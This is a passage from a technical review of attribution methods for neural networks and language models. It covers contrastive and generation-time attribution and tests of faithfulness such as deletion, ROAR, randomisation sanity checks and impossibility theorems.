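For methods that are linear in the target, the contrastive scores are the scores for one output minus the scores for the other. In the running example, (1/2, 1/2) − (1, −1) = (−1/2, 3/2). The score of 3/2 for x2 combines the 1/2 it adds to A with the 1 it subtracts from B, and the contrastive score alone does not show this split. The gradient norm is not linear, so its contrastive version has to subtract the gradients before taking the norm.

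Yin and Neubig illustrate the method with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". A single-output explanation attributed the prediction mostly to "from". That word matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" or "walking" would fit equally well. The important word was "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when the foil was "walking", perhaps because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

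To test this more widely, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one word, with only one acceptable sentence in each pair. Another word in the sentence decides which version is acceptable. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They wrote rules to find this deciding word and checked how highly each method ranked it. For GPT-2, the table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the deciding word, so a perfect method scores 1.

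| Choice the model has to make | Gradient times input | Same, contrastive | Erasure | Same, contrastive | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "herself" or "himself" | 0.468 | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.964 | 0.718 |
| "themselves" or "herself" | 0.497 | 0.860 | 0.728 | 0.951 | 0.741 |
| Noun right after "this" or "those" | 0.983 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.363 | 0.449 |
| Same, with an adjective in between | 0.354 | 0.482 | 0.583 | 0.680 | 0.406 |

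Contrastive targets did much better for pronouns, whose deciding word was about three tokens back on average. They did worse when the deciding word came immediately before the prediction. Gradient times input tends to favour the preceding token, so it scored almost perfectly in those cases, and its score fell sharply when an adjective came between the two words. In most cases, the benefit of a contrastive target grew with the distance to the deciding word. Like similar tests, this one assumes that the model used the word that determines the grammatically correct prediction.

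Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, for a total of 4,000 answers. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input, and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With erasure they were right 63.1% of the time, and with contrastive erasure 64.6%. The contrastive versions thus improved accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points more than the ordinary ones. When GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word, students given contrastive explanations were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The contrastive versions had a much greater effect on how useful the explanations seemed. The students found 65% of the contrastive erasure explanations useful, compared with 47% of the ordinary ones.

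The choice of foil determines what kind of evidence the scores reveal. Yin and Neubig compared explanations for 10,000 possible foils and found that similar foils often had similar explanations. For the target "he", for instance, "she", "her" and "hers" formed a group. In an English-to-French example, the model translated "your" as the formal "votre". The single-output explanation highlighted only words in the English sentence. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the explanation also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", the formal words that the model had already produced. A user who doesn't suspect a problem with formality would have no reason to choose that foil.

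### When outputs become inputs

The translation model generated the words "Vous" and "pouvez" before they became part of its input. A language model generates its response one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input used to predict the next. Anyone explaining the response therefore has to specify whether these earlier outputs can receive credit.

Nguyen proposes that researchers report five choices with every set of scores, and calls the combination an Attribution Contract:

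- the score, such as the logit or log-probability of a token
- what stays fixed while the method varies the input
- the output to explain, such as one token or the whole response
- the process by which the model generates text
- the eligible features, meaning those that can receive credit

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." The table gives three contracts for explaining this translation.

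| Question | Score | Fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which earlier tokens helped to predict "noir"? | Log-probability of "noir" | Nothing | Prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt tokens explain "noir", given the words before it? | Log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | Prompt |
| Which prompt tokens explain the whole translation? | Log-probability of the whole translation | The translation | Prompt |

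In Nguyen's illustration, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est" under the first contract and to "black" under the second. The calculation still includes the fixed words, but the method doesn't vary them.

Across the 120 Natural Questions items, under the first contract, the tokens that the model had already generated received an average of 29% of the attribution, counting positive and negative scores alike. The question received 25% and the system prompt, which contains general instructions, 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the one that marks the beginning of the text. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, and the shares may differ for longer responses.

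Fixing the generated tokens also changed how the prompt tokens ranked. The rank correlation between the two sets of prompt scores was 0.63, and on average about half of the top five tokens were the same. Deleting the generated tokens' scores from the first set would not have produced the second, because the path from the baseline passes through different inputs when part of the text stays fixed.

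Nguyen calls confusing these contracts the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that the document does not contain. An investigator computes scores for the invented word, with both the document and the unfinished summary as eligible features. The summary's preceding words get most of the credit, so the investigator concludes that the document did not contribute to the error. But the scores show only which tokens helped to predict the next one, and the preceding words of a sentence nearly always do. To find out which part of the document contributed, the investigator should hold the summary fixed up to the invented word and score only the document. This might identify a misleading passage, whereas the first explanation might suggest changing how the model generates text.

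A diffusion language model starts with a masked or noisy sequence and refines it in stages, so there is no fixed next token to explain. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", one can ask which prompt words explain the answer, and also at which stage "Paris" became the answer rather than another capital. Removing prompt words would not answer the second question, because the features there are the stages.

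### When the model switches paths

Integrated Gradients had a different problem on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its feedforward layers contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the router may switch experts, which makes the output jump.

Gradients do not measure jumps in a function's output. For example, if a function is 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 above it, its slope is zero on both sides of the jump. Integrated Gradients therefore gives x a score of zero, although the output rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. The proof of completeness does not apply to such functions.

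Nguyen measured the shortfall on 60 questions, as a percentage of the change in output that the scores should have added up to. One version reran the router at every point on the path, and the other kept the experts selected for the real input.

| Points on the path | Router chooses again | Experts stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

These figures are medians. Fixing the experts reduced the error for all 60 questions with 50 points and for 57 of them with 200 points, but did not eliminate it. Small trials on two other mixture-of-experts models showed a similar pattern. Fixing the experts also changes what the scores measure, because a token then gets no credit for influencing which experts the router selected.

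For comparison, Nguyen tested a diffusion language model whose discrete choices stay fixed during the calculation. The error generally fell as the number of points increased, reaching 13% with 2,048 points in one version. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of routing.

Incomplete scores can still rank tokens usefully. For 91% of the tokens OLMoE predicted, removing input tokens in order of their scores lowered the output faster than removing them at random. However, numerical errors on this model may also be part of the reason the rank correlations between its logit, probability and log-probability scores are low.

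### Following influence through earlier tokens

Holding the generated tokens constant avoids the self-attribution fallacy, but it also hides part of the prompt's influence. A misleading sentence in a document may cause an error early in a summary, and that error may cause the invented word later. When the early error is held constant, the document's score includes only its direct effect on the later word.

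Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace such indirect influence with a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations):

1. Use any attribution method to score all earlier tokens, including generated ones, for each generated token.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that the scores for each token add up to 1. These shares form a matrix A.
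3. Add up the influence along every path from the prompt to each generated token: Y = A + A² + A³ + ... = A(I − A)⁻¹.
4. Add the rows of Y for the tokens to explain, and report the scores of the prompt tokens.

Suppose a model generates an intermediate result and then an answer. The intermediate result gets 0.9 of its influence from prompt sentence 1 and 0.1 from sentence 2. The answer gets 0.2 from each sentence and 0.6 from the intermediate result. If we count only direct influence on the answer, the two sentences are equally important. With CAGE, which also includes influence through the intermediate result, sentence 1 scores 0.2 + 0.6·0.9 = 0.74 and sentence 2 scores 0.2 + 0.6·0.1 = 0.26.

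This is attention rollout applied to generated tokens instead of layers, and it has similar weaknesses. It assumes that influence passes on in fixed proportions. If the intermediate result took its number from sentence 1 and its wording from sentence 2, and the answer used only the number, sentence 2 would still get credit. Because CAGE removes negative scores, it also can't show which parts of a prompt counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz report that keeping the negative scores, or omitting the normalisation, made the explanations considerably worse.

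CAGE was tested with five underlying attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. One test inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic word problems and measured the proportion of necessary sentences that received between 50% and 150% of an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this figure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With a method that replaces one sentence at a time, the figure for the smaller Qwen model rose from 0.19 to 0.44. Evenly spread scores do better on this measure, but a model need not rely equally on every necessary sentence.

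Walker and Ewetz ran a deletion test, which does not depend on that assumption. They replaced prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original response fell. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, with average improvements of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) scores the steps in a model's written reasoning. Its method, AttriCoT, removes one prompt sentence or reasoning step at a time and measures the change in each later step's average log-probability per token. It then fits a linear model to the results. One forward pass gives the log-probabilities of all later steps, so the number of passes grows only linearly with the number of sentences and steps. On grade-school mathematics problems, AttriCoT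 scored up to 15–30% higher in a perturbation test than an earlier method that masks sentences.

When AttriCoT removes a step, it leaves all the others unchanged. If step 5 already states the answer, removing step 2 may hardly affect the final line, even if the model could not have reached step 5 without step 2. AttriCoT scores every pair of steps, so its results show the influence of step 2 on step 5 separately. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) traces similar indirect influence in models that read images, from parts of a picture through the generated reasoning to the answer.

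### Combining several measures for one token

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also developed their method for text generation, but it explains one predicted token at a time. It traces influence through the model's layers, and treats earlier generated tokens as ordinary input rather than following influence through them. The score for token i is

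M_i · (β S_i + γ I_i)

M_i is a share based on attention rollout and the length of token i's value vectors. S_i measures how quickly the slopes of the predicted token's log-probability change as the embedding of token i changes. I_i is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without token i. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

Only S_i depends on the word being explained. M_i depends on the position of the prediction, and I_i is computed over the whole vocabulary. None of the three can be negative, so HETA can't show that a token made the prediction less likely.

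Pramanik and colleagues include curvature because a slope can be zero even though a larger change in the input would affect the output. But curvature can also be zero, as it is for output A, which is flat around (1, 1). In their own example, the smooth function log(1 + exp(z)), the slope and curvature both shrink toward zero at about the same rate as z becomes very negative.

HETA nevertheless far outperformed nine other methods in the paper's tests. One test perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures how much the model's predictions shift. With the model GPT-J, HETA reached 10.3 on this test, while no other method exceeded 2.05. The test somewhat favours HETA, because I_i already measures how masking a token shifts the predictions.

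In another test, Pramanik and colleagues placed a passage from a story before a science passage that contained the answer to a question. They subtracted the credit given to the story from the credit given to the science passage. The result was 4.80 for HETA and 3.60 for the next best method. By their definition, a method's credit scores add up to 1, so the difference could not exceed 1 unless some scores were negative. The published figures must therefore use another scale, and only their order is easy to interpret. HETA also needs more time and memory than simpler methods. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Pramanik and colleagues computed the curvature in only the last six layers.

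### One token or the whole response?

A single token is a better target than the whole response for explaining a specific choice, such as a wrong name, number or pronoun. Targeting the whole response would combine that choice with many others, including punctuation and routine grammar. If the correct word is known, it is a natural foil to compare with the token the model produced.

Adding up the scores for several output tokens can also hide influence. In the Palm Coast example from Miglani and colleagues, the city's scores for golfing, hiking and cooking add up to only −0.07. A single score for all three hobbies would make the city look unimportant, although it strongly affected two of them.

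The whole response is a suitable target for questions such as which document supported an answer or which part of a prompt led to a harmful reply, because no single token represents what one wants to explain. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) uses the log-probability of the complete reasoning and answer. It computes this log-probability for the same response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens of interest masked, and divides the change among the masked tokens.

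DeltaTrace works backward through the network using average slopes between the two runs, much as DeepLIFT does. When attention weights and values both change, it splits their joint effect equally, so the scores still add up to the full change. Scores can be negative, and they can be summed to score a sentence or passage. In a deletion test on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. It did worse than FlashTrace, another recent method, on the three tasks where the model had to look up several different keys in a long text, but better on the three where it had to find several values of a single key.

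When the response is held fixed, the scores depend on its exact wording. If masking a passage makes the model give the same answer in different words, the log-probability of the original response falls and the passage gets credit, even though the answer did not depend on it. Generating new responses and comparing their answers would avoid this problem. But Wei and colleagues note that this requires far more computation, and that the scores would then describe the range of responses the model might give rather than the one the user received.

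## How can attribution scores be tested, and what can they not show?

An attribution method returns scores for any chosen target, whether or not those scores describe the model correctly. Nobody knows the correct scores for a large network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They check for consequences that faithful scores should have, or build cases in which they know part of the answer.

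### Deletion, insertion and ERASER

The deletion test removes features in the order of their scores:

1. Rank the input features from highest to lowest score.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with a baseline value, run the model and record the target. Then replace the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
3. Plot the recorded values and measure the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, the target should fall early if the scores are faithful, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better.

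ERASER, a benchmark for text models, uses two similar measures. If R is the set of highest-scoring tokens and p is the probability of the predicted class, then

comprehensiveness = p(all tokens) − p(all tokens except R)

sufficiency = p(all tokens) − p(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing R weakens the prediction, and sufficiency close to zero, because R alone is enough to maintain it. ERASER averages each score over several sizes of R, from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens.

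All these tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't show whether a feature's score should be 0.9 or 0.5. They can also conflict when features can replace each other. For output A of the running example, min(1, x1 + x2), let R contain only x1 and use the output itself in place of p. Sufficiency is then a perfect 0, but comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst value here.

### Tests need a target too

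A deletion test records a number computed from the model's output, and the choice of number can determine which ranking performs best. The table shows the values for the running example at (1, 1), with B = x1 − x2 and a baseline of (0, 0).

| Target in the test | Removing x1 first | Removing x2 first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | No difference |
| B | 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | x1 first |
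| A − B | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | x2 first |

A method that returns the same ranking for every target can't perform best on both of the targets B and A − B. A fair test of a target-dependent method has to use the same target that the method used to compute its scores.

### Do deletion tests favour perturbation methods?

A deletion test is itself a perturbation method, but it removes features cumulatively. If the test uses the same baseline as occlusion, no other method can do better than occlusion on the first step.

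Occlusion can still do worse than another method after the first removal. For the model min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.3·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, occlusion scores the features 0, 0 and 0.3. Removing x3 first, because it scores highest, and then the other two takes the output from 1.3 to 1, 1 and 0. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Removing features from the highest Shapley value to the lowest takes the output from 1.3 to 1.3, 0.3 and 0, which gives a smaller area under the curve and therefore a better result.

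Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) report a more general objection in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, which is that the tests give better scores to methods that internally use the same baseline as the test. For example, a test that turns pixels black penalises any method that ranks an already black region highly. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline avoids this penalty because it always gives such regions a score of zero, even if the classifier relies on them. The tests also run the model on unnatural inputs, as perturbation methods do.

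### Retraining after removal

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) deals with unnatural inputs by training new models on them. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes ROAR as removing the top t% of pixels from the training images, as ranked by the attribution method's maps, and training entirely new classifiers on what remains. If the maps marked the informative pixels, the new classifiers should be much less accurate. Because these classifiers were trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy can't be explained only by the images being unfamiliar.

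But the retrained classifiers may not use the same information as the original. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and the original model uses only x1. The correct explanation attributes the output entirely to x1. A model retrained without x1 can use x2 instead and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation would score as uninformative under ROAR. ROAR measures how much useful information the removed pixels contain that the rest of the image does not.

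The removal can also add information. If a map traces the outline of a bird, the gap it leaves is bird-shaped, and a new classifier can learn to recognise the gap. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training new models for every method and every value of t. It can't be run without access to the training data.

### Agreement with people

Another test compares the scores with human annotations, such as an outline of the object in a picture or the words that readers marked as evidence. This requires no changes to the input. But Colin and colleagues point out that it assumes the classifier relies on the same features as people do, which research on shortcuts in neural networks has shown to be false. For example, a correct heatmap for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would fail the test because it would highlight the snow instead of the animal. A program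 could also pass the test by outlining the animal without using the classifier.

### Inputs that cannot affect the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, avoid guessing what a model used by building one in which most of the input cannot matter. They start from an existing test, the Grid Pointing Game, which places four pictures of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and asks for an explanation of one class. The score is

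L = positive attribution inside the right picture / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and one that spreads credit evenly across the grid scores 1/4. However, the network processes the whole grid, so it may use features from the wrong picture. If two of the pictures show different breeds of dog, a map that gives some credit to the second dog may accurately describe a model that responded to both.

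Their own test, DiFull, removes this uncertainty. It passes each picture through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classifier head. The logit for the top-left picture cannot depend on the other three, so any credit they receive is wrong. This tests the null player axiom on a real network. Rao and colleagues also placed a second picture of the same class in the bottom-right corner, to detect methods that highlight anything typical of the class.

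Gradient methods were almost perfect because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM assigned attribution to both pictures of the class because it averages gradients over the whole grid before weighting its feature maps. RISE performed poorly because disconnected pixels share random masks with pixels that affect the output.

DiFull can prove that a score is wrong, but it can't assess the scores inside the connected picture. A method that only traced the edges in that picture and left the rest of the grid blank would pass.

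Rao and colleagues also found that some reported differences between methods came from comparing them at different layers. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, where it explains only the end of the network, and Integrated Gradients to the pixels. When both were applied to the last convolutional layer, they did about equally well on the Grid Pointing Game. Blurring the pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps made them much better at locating the right picture on the two networks tested.

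### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests heatmaps by changing the model instead of the input. The main test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and compares the new heatmap with the original after each step. A second version randomises a single layer and keeps the trained weights in the others. If the heatmap stays the same when the trained weights are replaced, it can't help anyone find errors in what the network learned.

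They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on their training examples by memorising them, but such networks do no better than guessing on new examples. An explanation that is the same for one of these networks and a properly trained one cannot show how images relate to labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM clearly failed. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero whenever it passes backward through a ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, the maps from these two methods hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model.

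Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In one example, the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the ranking by signed score lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input image remains visible in the scores even when the gradients are meaningless.

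Attention rollout, which ignores the classifier head, would fail the first step of the main test automatically.

### What can failing the test mean?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images may cause some failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar heatmaps would then be correct for both. They designed tasks in which the heatmaps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

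*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that randomisation and deletion-style tests give conflicting rankings of attribution methods. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients under randomisation, but clearly better in a deletion-style test that replaced image patches with blurred ones.

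They trace part of this gap to the way the randomisation test measures similarity. A common measure, SSIM (structural similarity), contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of about zero, so with variances of 1 and C = 0.01, the factor is about 0.005. That is almost no similarity, which counts as an excellent result in this test. A method that returned random numbers would therefore pass, and the noise in ordinary gradients also improves their result by lowering the similarity.

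The network itself can also keep an attribution map similar after its upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no upper layers can, whether trained or random, so a faithful map will show the grass as irrelevant before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, the original signal can also bypass a randomised layer. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34 and found that the logits before and after were still clearly correlated. When randomisation barely changes a model, its explanation should stay nearly the same.

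Researchers have tried to repair both the methods and the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients of all the labels' logits, not only the chosen label's, and removes pixels that this comparison marks as irrelevant. With this change, gradient times input and LRP pass the test. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two variants of the test. One averages over noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other checks whether explanations become more complex when the whole network is random, which avoids the need for a similarity measure.

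### How researchers use the test in 2026

The randomisation test remains common, but recent papers treat it as a minimum requirement rather than a way to rank methods. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains a weather model's forecasts, says that attributions must pass the test to be trustworthy, but that passing does not prove they are scientifically valid. Researchers have also become more careful about how they measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* uses two measures other than SSIM because of the work by Binder and colleagues.

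But no single similarity measure is reliable on its own. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after full randomisation, which alone would suggest a clear failure, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. The cosine score is misleading here because it is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found the opposite conflict, in which the ranking stayed the same but another measure fell. After the last three layers of an image classifier were randomised, the maps of a method related to LRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but an SSIM of only about 0.5.

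*FedXCrop* (2026), which detects crop diseases in photographs, uses the test to check how far its heatmaps can be trusted. The numbers are rank correlations with the original maps for 40 images.

| Randomised part of the network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad located diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM, but *FedXCrop* discounts this result because SmoothGrad's maps depended so little on the classifier. This precaution is reasonable, though the weak dependence does not prove that the maps were wrong. The lower layers were still intact in the first two rows and may already have determined which regions could matter.

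### When methods disagree

If tests can't identify the best method, users might compute several explanations and look for agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared less about the score values than about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

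Krishna and colleagues used these concerns to define measures of agreement between explanations. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement also requires each feature to have the same position in both lists. Krishna and colleagues used these measures to compare LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on four datasets.

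- For a neural network that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants.
- For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

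Feature agreement was higher for the defendants, but that means little because the data had only seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three, which guarantees an agreement of at least 0.6.

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients divide the output among the inputs. These two approaches gave opposite answers in the investment example. On the defendant data, the methods within each pair agreed strongly, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Minor choices can also cause disagreement. SmoothGrad can differ from the gradient because of the amount of noise, and LIME can differ from KernelSHAP because of how samples are weighted.

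In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more about them, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

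Explanations can also differ between training runs of the same model. *Signal or noise*, an evaluation of attribution for electrocardiograms, trained networks on the same data from different random starting points. All were accurate, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. Two accurate networks can still compute different functions, so this result does not establish the conflict with implementation invariance that the paper reports. The maps may be faithful to networks that rely on different parts of the signal.

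*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this problem has no complete solution when features are correlated. Suppose one model relies more on x1 and another, equally good, relies more on x2. Any method that ranks x1 against x2 must either rank them differently for the two models or be wrong about at least one model. The only way to avoid this is to leave x1 and x2 unranked. The proof checker Lean has verified a version of the four-line proof.

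### What can someone infer from the scores?

A different theorem applies even to a single model and a single method. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) treats the use of an explanation as a test between two hypotheses. For example, a user may want to know whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. The user answers by applying some rule to the scores.

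A rule that ignores the scores and answers "raise" with probability q is right with probability q when the output rises and 1 − q when it falls, and these probabilities add up to 1. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and to moderately rich model classes, a condition that neural networks easily meet. In these cases, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a sum above 1, so in the worst case any such rule does no better than guessing.

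Two models with a single input illustrate the idea of the proof. The input to explain is x = 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score for x | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| g = min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Completeness gives both models a score of 1, because their outputs at the input and the baseline alone determine the score. Every rule therefore treats f and g the same, so one that answers "raise" with probability q is right with probability q about f and 1 − q about g. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up several such functions, one for each feature. The class of models must include functions that bend between the baseline and the input. If a user knows that the model is linear, g is impossible and the score reveals the direction.

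Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to other common tasks, including identifying spurious features and algorithmic recourse (finding a change that would alter a decision). The result does not show that the scores are incorrect, because both models' outputs did rise by 1 between the baseline and the input, and x was responsible for the whole rise. The error is using that fact to predict what would happen next.

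The theorem also doesn't establish how often real networks resemble g. The bound that Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved suggests that the scores may be a good guide for smooth models with little curvature, but a user who sees only the scores can't tell whether their model is one of these. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient correctly gives 1 for f and −1 for g, but it would be a poor guide to larger changes to the input.

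Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. In the example, running the models at x = 1.1 gives 1.1 for f and 0.9 for g, which answers the question. They report that repeated queries can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. The approach works best for someone who already has a specific question. A person who opens a heatmap to find out which of thousands of pixels to ask about can't query every combination of them, though the heatmap may help them choose which queries to make.

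The theorem applies to SHAP because SHAP satisfies completeness and linearity. Summaries often make the theorem broader than it is. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. They recommend reporting the assumptions behind the scores, which helps when two methods disagree because they use different baselines. It doesn't help here, since the baseline is 0 for both f and g.

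### Features that the model uses but that predict nothing

Attribution scores can correctly describe what a model uses and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Suppose an instrument's reading x1 is the sum of a signal and unrelated noise, and x2 measures only the noise. Output B, x1 − x2, then recovers the signal exactly. Computing it requires x2, so attribution methods rightly give x2 a nonzero score, even though x2 on its own has no statistical relationship with the signal.

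Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the gradient, LRP, LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give suppressors credit, and notes that deletion-style tests do too. A doctor who took a high score as a sign that x2 was linked to a disease would be mistaken, and no test of faithfulness to the model would reveal the mistake.

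### Do attributions help people predict a model?

Colin and colleagues tested whether explanations helped 1,150 online participants predict an image classifier's answers. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without heatmaps, so an explanation could help only by teaching them something general about the classifier. A control group saw heatmaps that did not depend on the classifier.

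One classifier used the background to tell wolves from huskies, another separated two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often participants predicted the classifier's answer correctly in the last session.

| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
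| Control heatmap | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Gradient times input | 67.9% | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three sessions, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant benefit for the wolves and huskies. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave one for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

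Deletion test scores did not predict which explanations were useful. In the two scenarios where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. The comparison covered only six methods and three datasets, so it is weak evidence that faithfulness and usefulness conflict. It is still a good reason not to treat a deletion score as a measure of both.

Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox result reflects a limit of attribution itself. A heatmap shows where in the image the classifier's evidence is, but not what the evidence is. Snow behind a wolf is easy to recognise once it is highlighted, but if the heatmap highlights a fox's ear, the participant still doesn't know whether its width, colour or outline mattered. Heatmaps helped less on datasets where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits the explanation, although the three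 datasets also differed in other ways. The participants were not specialists, and someone who knew foxes well might have learned more from the same heatmaps.

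## Do target-dependent scores explain predictions better in practice?

A target-dependent method can explain a prediction better only if its scores change correctly with the target. Several methods that accept a target return almost the same scores for every target. Some do worse in tests than attention rollout, which doesn't use a target.

### Methods that accept a target but barely respond to it

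Chefer and colleagues tested this on an early vision transformer, ViT-base, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They computed heatmaps for the class that the model predicted and separately for the true class. They then masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in order of relevance and measured how the model's accuracy changed. A better heatmap gives a larger area under the accuracy curve when the least relevant pixels are masked first, and a smaller area when the most relevant pixels are masked first.

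| Method | Least relevant first, predicted class | Same, true class | Most relevant first, predicted class | Same, true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 53.10 | – | 20.05 | – |
| Last-layer attention | 45.55 | – | 23.99 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 42.02 | 34.06 | 33.56 |
| Relevance propagation | 43.49 | 43.49 | 41.94 | 41.93 |
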